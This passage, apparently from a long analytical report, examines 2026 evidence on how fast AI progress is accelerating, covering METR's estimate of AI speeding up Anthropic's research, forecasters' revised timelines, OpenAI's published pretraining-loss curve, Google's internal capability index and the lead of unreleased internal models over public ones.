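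METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in total compute. METR also partly agrees with the objection, since it thinks non-AI factors were important in late 2025. But on METR's account, the pace stayed high over the following year while AI replaced something else as its main cause. This could happen if the gains from the first cause ran out as AI became more useful. Cotra's argument that sustaining a faster pace takes ever more help from AI makes this more plausible. But the simpler explanation is that whatever raised the slope in 2025 is still raising it, and readers can't see why METR rejected that explanation.

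More data could help separate these explanations. A single change in training methods should produce a steeper but straight line, while growing help from AI could make the line curve upwards. dprkay thought the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and had reached twice the old pace only recently, which would fit growing help from AI. The error bars are too large to confirm this, and dprkay acknowledged that the pattern might be noise.

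*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argued that OpenAI's latest models are not far behind Anthropic's, so AI should be speeding up research at OpenAI about as much as at Anthropic. Data that OpenAI released in November show its researchers using about ten times as many tokens as in July and writing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

That is a reason to distrust code and tokens as measures of research progress. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because AI might help people choose better experiments even though computing power limits how many they can run. The two companies may also use AI differently.

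### The effect on forecasts

Before the assessment, many researchers had expected a much smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

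The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, responded within five days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named METR's report as the biggest single source for their new forecasts. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down substantially. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given a 50% chance of its arrival before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

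They took METR's figures to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, the product calculated above. This put the pace five months ahead of *AI 2027* and far outside what their own model had predicted less than three months before. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a factor of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was less than 4%.

The group used several methods to turn this into dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to work on, gave July or September 2027. Extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model produces many possible futures. Among those with a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May gave a later date, because it implied slower growth than in most of those futures.

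Filtering a model in this way treats METR's estimate as a fact, although METR described it as highly uncertain. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chance of a factor of at least 1.7 was 4% before the assessment, and that METR would report a figure like this 70% of the time if the factor were that high and 10% of the time if it were lower. The assessment would then raise the chance to 23%. The chance would exceed one-half only if METR would report such a figure less than about 3% of the time when the factor was below 1.7.

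The forecasters had good reasons to go further than that calculation. Their model's 4% was doubtful, and they were looking for faults in the model that would explain the surprise. They also had other evidence, including a graph from Anthropic of how much of its research AI does at different levels of automation, which pointed to late 2027. But METR's data also comes from Anthropic, so an error in the company's view of its own progress could affect both the data and the graph.

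The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that its modelling might contain errors and asked for corrections, but thought errors were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions. Those conclusions depend more on where the true pace lies within METR's range. An overall pace of 1.3, which would not have surprised METR, implies an AI factor of about 1.2. That is within the range Greenblatt had predicted before the assessment, and it would have given forecasters little reason to change their dates.

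## OpenAI's pretraining loss and Google's internal index

METR's staff could at least read Anthropic's records before judging how fast the company was improving its models. In October and November 2026, Google and OpenAI reported their progress using measurements that nobody outside the companies could repeat. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Google said how fast its internal capability index was rising.

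### What the loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss depends only on the first stage.

To measure pretraining loss, the developer gives the base model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −log p over the text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the logarithm is natural and that the loss is also called "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss.

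Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The values of −log p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

No model can reach a loss of zero, because a text contains choices that nobody could foresee, such as the name a programmer gives to a variable. Researchers describe the effect of computing power with a scaling law:

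L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

Here C is the computing used in training, A and α are constants fitted to experiments, and E is the loss that no amount of computing can remove. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. If α is 0.1, halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or about 1,000, times as much computing.

The law predicts that if a company multiplies its training compute by the same factor every year, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. Better methods or training data can offset this slowdown by changing A or α.

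### OpenAI's curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). They cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model from November. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

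The table gives some of the losses, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). It also shows the scores oaoage lists for four of the models on Anthropic's AECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
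| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Model that began producing major mathematics results | About 0.76 | – |

The chart does not show how much computing power OpenAI used to train each model, which Raschka would have liked to see. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of a fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data. The loss also doesn't measure the benefit of written reasoning. A model may solve far more problems if it works through them before answering, but its base model's loss stays the same.

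### Seven times faster

Two days later, METR published its analysis of the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). They plotted the losses by release date and, leaving out the unreleased model, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and just under one year at the later rate.

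The increase in the rate is striking because standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, but the exact ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is less certain. METR has since given a range of about 4 to 10, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier rate is so small that slight changes in its estimate have a large effect on the ratio. With the later rate at 0.156, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and 0.016 gives a ratio of 10.

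The significance of a fall in loss also depends on E, which nobody can read directly from the chart. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If E is 0.30, the reducible loss falls by 25%, from 0.20 to 0.15. If E is 0.40, it falls by 50%, from 0.10 to 0.05. If α is 0.1 and methods don't improve, the first reduction would take about 18 times as much computing and the second about 1,000 times.

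The same uncertainty affects METR's ratio. If E is zero, a decline of 0.022 a year at GPT-4's level removes 2.4% of the reducible loss each year, and a decline of 0.156 a year at a loss of 0.76 removes 20.5%, 8.5 times as much. If E is 0.50, the percentages are 5.4% and 60%, and the ratio is about 11. The acceleration looks large either way, but the progress each step represents could differ several times over depending on E.

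### Whether the test text distorts the curve

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this but considered it possible, and noted that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. A small sample makes each loss measurement less precise, though using the same text for every model cancels some of the error in comparisons between them.

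The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may be one source of distortion. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the losses in the chart are adjusted for the change. Suppose the values of −log p add up to 910 over a sample of code. If the old tokenizer splits the sample into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.91. If the new one splits it into 950 longer tokens, the loss is 0.96, although the model predicts the code equally well.

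*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, compared 19 models from five families and found that tokenizer differences could change perplexity by up to 21.6%. That corresponds to about 0.2 in the loss, more than the fall from GPT-4's loss to 0.76. This was their most extreme case, on a different kind of text, so the effect on OpenAI's curve is probably smaller. An uncorrected tokenizer change in 2024 could have hidden some of OpenAI's progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger, but it could not have produced the steep fall in 2026 by itself.

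Changes in training data are harder to correct for. A company that adds more code to its training data will probably get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves little at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided comparing losses on a fixed text for a similar reason. They trained small models with typical methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If data matter as much in OpenAI's far larger models, changes in the training mix could explain a good part of its curve.

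Some evidence suggests that using code as the test text does little harm. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of 19 freely downloadable models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects skill at code alone, although OpenAI may have changed its training data in ways that the developers of these models did not.

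### Catching up or speeding up

Even an accurate curve doesn't explain why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, had described Spud, a base model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, fixing the pretraining problems would have let OpenAI apply all that research and use computing power it couldn't use well before. gw did not claim to be certain of this, but thought METR should have included it as the default explanation.

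If this explanation is right, the slow years make the recent rate look more unusual than it is. The loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of about 0.06 a year. The rate since February is between two and three times that average. The faster progress would also end once OpenAI had used up its backlog, unless its research had lastingly improved.

Anthropic's data provide a partial test. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's own loss curve. Each company tests its models on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thought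 this might be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

That pattern supports gw's explanation for part of OpenAI's acceleration, because a company without a long stall should show a smaller change, as Anthropic does. But the explanation is specific to OpenAI, so it would not account for a faster fall at Anthropic. Better methods, more computing power or help from AI could have affected both companies.

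Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said people tended to overestimate this figure. If so, outsiders have probably underestimated how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods and data. But we can't tell from a limit on each model's computing how fast computing grew each year, so we can't use it to determine why the loss fell faster.

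### Large gains with little change in loss

Kaplan's main objection was that loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. In the clearest example from the table above, GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the AECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

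OpenAI's longer record fits this objection. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company's pretraining loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During those years, OpenAI improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so pretraining loss alone would not have shown most of its progress.

In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster, but Techkoll reported that METR found no matching change in Epoch's ECI or in METR's own capability index. A sevenfold increase in how fast the loss falls therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The sevenfold figure also measures something different from the factor of about 2 that METR estimated for Anthropic.

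Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. They suggested that a model's performance depends on both its base model and how well it uses extra output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Both ECI and METR's index let models use those tokens flexibly. If OpenAI relied more on longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and more on better base models in 2026, overall capability could have risen steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 fits this idea, but METR presented the idea as a hypothesis, and the note had received less review than METR's usual reports.

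Some of Anthropic's newest data are more useful because they include both loss and a capability score. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts end with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than earlier models and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on capability. A lower loss alone might have meant only that the model was better at predicting Anthropic's code. The higher capability score makes a broader improvement more likely, but Anthropic produced both figures.

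### Loss as a limit on capability

Pachocki published the curve to support a proposal. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki argued that most methods for building AI use abilities that models gain from being trained to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. In his view, tracking how well models predict text is therefore key to understanding progress.

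Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, although it can't fall below E. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could make that forecast before reinforcement learning, when the model still lacked most of its practical skills.

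Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the rate METR measured, it would drop from 0.76 to that range in roughly five to six months. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. However, nobody has a tested rule for predicting specific abilities from loss. Mowshowitz quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

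A single limit on loss could also permit a stronger model and forbid a weaker one. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have allowed o3, at 0.902, and ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, even though o3 scored higher on the AECI. Kaplan warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a limit would slow progress. He used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted their ECI scores to their base models' loss and their own release dates. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. On those figures, a limit would cut progress to 52% of its current pace, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The slowdown could be smaller in practice, because companies that could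 no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov was also unsure whether the result applied to the leading companies' models.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that companies could change the figure through their choice of training set-up or test format. For example, a company could alter a model so that it always assigns 10% of its probability to a meaningless symbol, then remove that symbol from its answers. Every correct token would get 90% of its former probability, so the loss would rise by −log 0.9, or about 0.11. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.81 but would be just as useful. An inspector with access to the model could easily find this trick, but someone who saw only the reported loss could not.

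The objection is weaker against the historical curve. OpenAI used one fixed text for all its models and had no limit to avoid when Pachocki published the curve. Under a binding limit, outsiders would need to check the text, the tokenizer and the base model. Kaplan proposed using several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

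### Google's index and its lab chief's remark

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

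The index is more relevant to the pace of progress than the share of code that AI writes is. But outsiders can't rerun it, and a steady rise can have several causes. For example, saturated benchmarks could hide a recent acceleration. Assumptions matter too, since a change in the assumed difficulty of tasks altered METR's estimate for Anthropic. The 88% figure doesn't settle the question either, because it combines changes that people largely designed with changes that needed only a little guidance.

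In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in Google's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term refers to AI that helps to build its successors.

Both statements can be true, because the index measures the pace of progress and Kavukcuoglu was describing one cause of that progress. Suppose people and computing power once raised the index by 10 points a year. If easy ideas have become scarcer, the same inputs might now add only 6 points, with AI adding the other 4. The index would still rise at the same pace, but AI would account for 40% of the gain, and progress would have slowed without it.

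The pace may also have changed between the two statements. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count. But more frequent releases are not in themselves evidence of faster progress. A company whose models improve by 12 points a year can release a model with a 6-point gain every six months or one with a 1-point gain every month.

The October report is the better evidence on pace, since Google based it on a measured trend. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no figure for AI's contribution, and the head of a lab has reason to make its new models sound impressive. Google could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing index scores for Argon, Carbon and Neon and the dates it finished training them. If the scores followed the earlier trend, the lab's faster releases would not reflect faster progress. A sharp rise above that trend after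 October would suggest that the October report was out of date.

### An outside test of Gemini 4 Carbon

Outsiders got one independent measurement of Google's progress before a model went on general sale. On 28 October, when only selected users had access to Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its own index, nine points above Argon. Unlike Google's internal index, this index allowed comparison with rival companies' models, and Google could not choose which results it included.

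The result confirmed that Google had a model stronger than Argon, but it wasn't much help in estimating how quickly the company was improving. Argon had gone on general sale on 13 October, 15 days earlier. Nine points in 15 days would be 219 points a year, which is plainly not Google's rate of progress. Google had probably been developing the two models at the same time, so the 15 days between their public dates don't show how long the improvement took.

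Carbon's lead was also brief. By 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. Its test gave a dependable comparison for late October but could not show whether Google's internal index had been rising steadily. To check that, an outside tester would need to run the same benchmarks on a series of Google's models, including unreleased ones, and know when each was finished.

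## The capability trend with and without internal models

Outsiders can track several years of AI progress using comparable scores for many models, but the longest series of such scores covers only models that the public could use.

### The public trend

Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The 14-point rate is based on 13 record-setting models, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table compares five record scores with a straight line fitted to those 13 models.

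| Model | Public from | ECI | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 169 | 165.3 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | +6.1 |

The last two scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Six days later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. At the old rate, a lead of six points over the line equals about five months of progress. Epoch's scores shift a little as it adds data, so combining figures from September and November introduces some error. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 154.0 in Epoch's analysis from the turn of the year and scores 153.1 now. But models from two companies are well above the line, so a mistake in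 one score is unlikely to explain the gap.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can do, is also growing faster. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

Part of this difference could come from the change in tasks. METR (2026) warned in January that the trend was somewhat sensitive to which tasks the suite contained, and the November suite has many new ones. ErnestScribbler pointed to a possible bias in the opposite direction. If METR had its strongest people time the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical specialist would need. Recent models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be even shorter. ErnestScribbler asked METR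 for the data needed to test this.

Both measures mostly use tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly. Newsroom America reported that METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and that the models did worse than people. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

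Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found a similar pattern. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on work under such limits. However, Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

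The benchmark trend may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best model on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

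This is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a model can take over. But Naam was testing an extrapolation, and one objection the article addresses is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the tasks of a given length are impossible, no model can succeed on 80% of them. This problem affects the comparison over time less, provided the mix of tasks stayed similar. OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

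### Adding the internal snapshots

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of the company. The assessment included a graph with several models that never went on sale. According to Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, METR dated these internal snapshots by when most Anthropic employees could use them.

Mowshowitz explained that capabilities kept rising steeply in the later internal models, which a single large step with Mythos can't account for. With only the public models, a reader could argue that Anthropic had taken that one step and otherwise progressed at its old pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to METR's 1.9.

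In August, it was reasonable to read the trend as one step, because Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models looked like a jump followed by a pause. The top score rose from 155.0 in February to 162.5 in June, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6.

Then Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, 11.5 points above Fable 5 after five months. If Anthropic had returned in June to its earlier pace of about 13 points a year, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 168. The public series now suggests the same trend as the internal one, although two separate jumps five months apart would be hard to distinguish from steadily faster growth. METR published its graph four days before Fable 5.2 came out, so in this case readers got very little advance notice from the internal models.

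A trend that includes internal models should date every model the same way. Suppose staff can use each model two months before its release, and two models released 14 months apart differ by 20 points. The pace is about 17 points a year. If a graph dates the first model by its release and the second by staff access, the gap shrinks to 12 months and the pace appears to be 20 points a year. Analysts can avoid this error by using staff-access dates for the older models too, but companies rarely publish them.

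### How a changing delay distorts the trend

If a company releases every model four months after its staff get it, the public capability trend lags the internal one by four months but has the same slope. The slopes differ only when the delay changes.

Suppose a company's internal models gain g points a year, and over a period of T months the delay grows from d₀ to d₁ months. The public gain over that period is

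g × (T − (d₁ − d₀))/12.

If the best internal model gains 20 points a year and the delay before public release grows from one month to four during the year, the best public model gains only 15 points that year. It starts the year matching what staff had one month earlier and ends it matching what they had four months earlier, so the public sees nine months of internal progress in twelve months (20 × 9/12 = 15).

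A growing delay can completely hide an acceleration. If the company's internal pace had just risen from 15 points a year to 20, the public trend would still continue at 15.

If a company's models improve internally by 20 points a year and its release delay shrinks from four months to one over a year, the public sees 15 months of progress in that year, or 25 points. The company's progress then looks 25% faster than it is. This effect is temporary because the delay can't fall below zero. A four-month delay holds back less than 7 points, and once the company has released them, the public trend must return to the internal pace. The delay can, however, grow indefinitely. If the company stops releasing models, the public trend becomes flat while the internal trend continues.

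The few dates available don't show whether the delay between Anthropic's staff getting a model and the public getting a comparable one has grown or shrunk. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the public got its first model of that class 15 weeks later. METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, about seven weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. Anthropic's staff may have had Mythos 5.2 well before METR did, so seven weeks is a minimum.

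### The choice of reference period

A claim that progress has doubled in speed also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with a period that began in March 2024, but Cotra described the same finding as a comparison with the previous twelve months.

Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models rose by about 24 points a year between Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The table compares that pace with the pace in four possible reference periods to show how much the choice of period can matter.

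| Reference period | First and last Claude model | Points a year | Acceleration since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 – September 2025 | 3 Opus, Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| October 2024 – September 2025 | Updated 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| October 2024 – February 2025 | Updated 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | 21.9 | 1.1 |
| February – September 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 2.8 |

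The results for the two long periods are nearly the same, so the difference between METR's wording and Cotra's hardly matters here. The first row, which uses only public models, reproduces METR's 1.9. This is some evidence that the figure doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's private benchmarks, though a rate calculated from two endpoints is rough.

Results for the short periods differ widely because each period begins or ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, which scored well above its predecessor. Four months is too short to show a sustained rate. An analyst could get a dramatic result by starting the reference period just after a large jump, or a dull one by ending it there.

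How much the industry as a whole has sped up depends mainly on whether the comparison includes the time before reasoning models. The public record rose by about 21 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.2, which were released almost a year apart. That is 1.5 times the rate since September 2024 (14 points a year) and 3.5 times the rate for models without reasoning (6 points a year). This speedup came on top of an earlier one, as Epoch AI estimated that growth in its index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% that October.

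The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. In April, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and for other models did best. Several curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well, but they imply much faster future progress.

Epoch also checked whether frequent releases were making progress look faster. It drew a line between successive record scores and read off a value for every day, so that a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one. Its main conclusions stayed the same. But the method can't correct for a growing delay, because it also uses release dates.

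### How far ahead the internal models were

Brinton used METR's graph to estimate Anthropic's internal lead. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton subtracted the score of the company's best public model from the score of its best internal one. The average gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's AECI.

Counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the average to 5.4 points, and another adjustment lowers it to 4.5. The increase is about as large as expected. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of about 210 days, which left Claude Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's best public model. Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 points lower on Epoch's index, and that difference over 19 days adds about 0.4 points to the average for the whole period.

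Converting the 5-point gap into time is much less certain. It equals four months of progress at the 15 points a year that METR's figures imply for the reference period, but two months at the recent pace of about 29 points a year. Four months is how long Anthropic would once have needed to close such a gap, while two months is the better guide to how long the public will wait for an equally good model. The choice of rate matters far more than whether the gap is 4.5 points or 5.4. Epoch's 14 points a year would be the wrong rate to use, because a point on the AECI is not the same as a point on Epoch's index.

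The gap may be inflated. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raised the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. If staff use those benchmarks to decide which experimental models to keep, the newest internal model will tend to do better on them than on other work. METR has suggested that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would count against this, but outsiders can't test either idea on private benchmarks.

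Brinton's figure also compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's own public models. GPT-5.5 Pro went on sale on 23 April with a score of 161.7 on Epoch's index, almost 6 points above Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, which had 155.9. During those weeks, Anthropic's internal models therefore led what the public could use by much less than they led Anthropic's own products, at least in general ability. OpenAI also had internal models, but no comparable graph exists for them.

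An average also can't show whether the lead is growing. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, argued that this is the key question, because an unreleased model may help its developer build the next one before rivals catch up with the last. If that happened on a large scale, the gap would widen with each generation. Comparing the spring and autumn averages would be a simple first test, though with so few models, a difference of a point or two would mean little.

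### What employees say

Where scores are missing, reporters and forecasters rely on people who have used the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees doubted these could be released safely. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. The sources did not claim that any model surpassed people in virtually every field.

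The report is good evidence that a gap exists. Anthropic's own December charts also show a November model scoring well above Fable 5.2, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But "far more powerful" could mean a lead of 5 points or 15, so the report is little help in estimating the size of the gap.

The two dozen sources may also not be independent. If they heard the same internal presentations or repeated each other's impressions, they are closer to a handful of independent witnesses. Worried employees are also more likely to contact a reporter than those who think the new models are a modest improvement. If two companies have 8,000 employees between them and only 1% are alarmed, that is still 80 people, more than enough for such an article.

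The sources probably have a motive to stress how powerful their employer's models are, either because they want the company to slow down or because they own its shares. But saying that a company can't safely sell its best product is not good news for investors, and the sources took some risk by speaking.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own detriment, and it had already delayed pretraining of one recent model to allow for more security. Slower releases lengthen the delay before the public can use a model, so the trend in public models makes progress look slower than it is. Delaying training also slows the trend in internal models.

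Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in a post reproduced by Liberty that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra was probably OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage". According to the post, productivity had jumped so much that the company brought some plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to its autumn developer conference.

Sottiaux was promoting a product that had gone on sale two days earlier, and the claim covers only some plans, presumably those that benefited most. Outsiders can check whether new products appeared at the conference, but not whether OpenAI had expected them to take until mid-2027. Building products sooner is also different from making models improve faster.

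OpenAI's usage figures are less personal but have a similar limit. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Liberty noted that the first figure doesn't mean research was going 3.1 times as fast.

According to Todd, the median researcher in Anthropic's February staff survey said that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. Staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview in April and a twelvefold gain in October. In a separate survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. None had thought this possible for Opus 4.6.

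The rise in these figures is more informative than their level. If people always report twice their true gain, the ratio between two surveys is still accurate, and the sixfold rise since February would be real. But the surveys used different kinds of average and different groups of people, and Todd thought those who use AI most were more likely to answer. METR had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff. The results fit the view that newer internal models are considerably more useful, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

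### If the scale has no equal intervals

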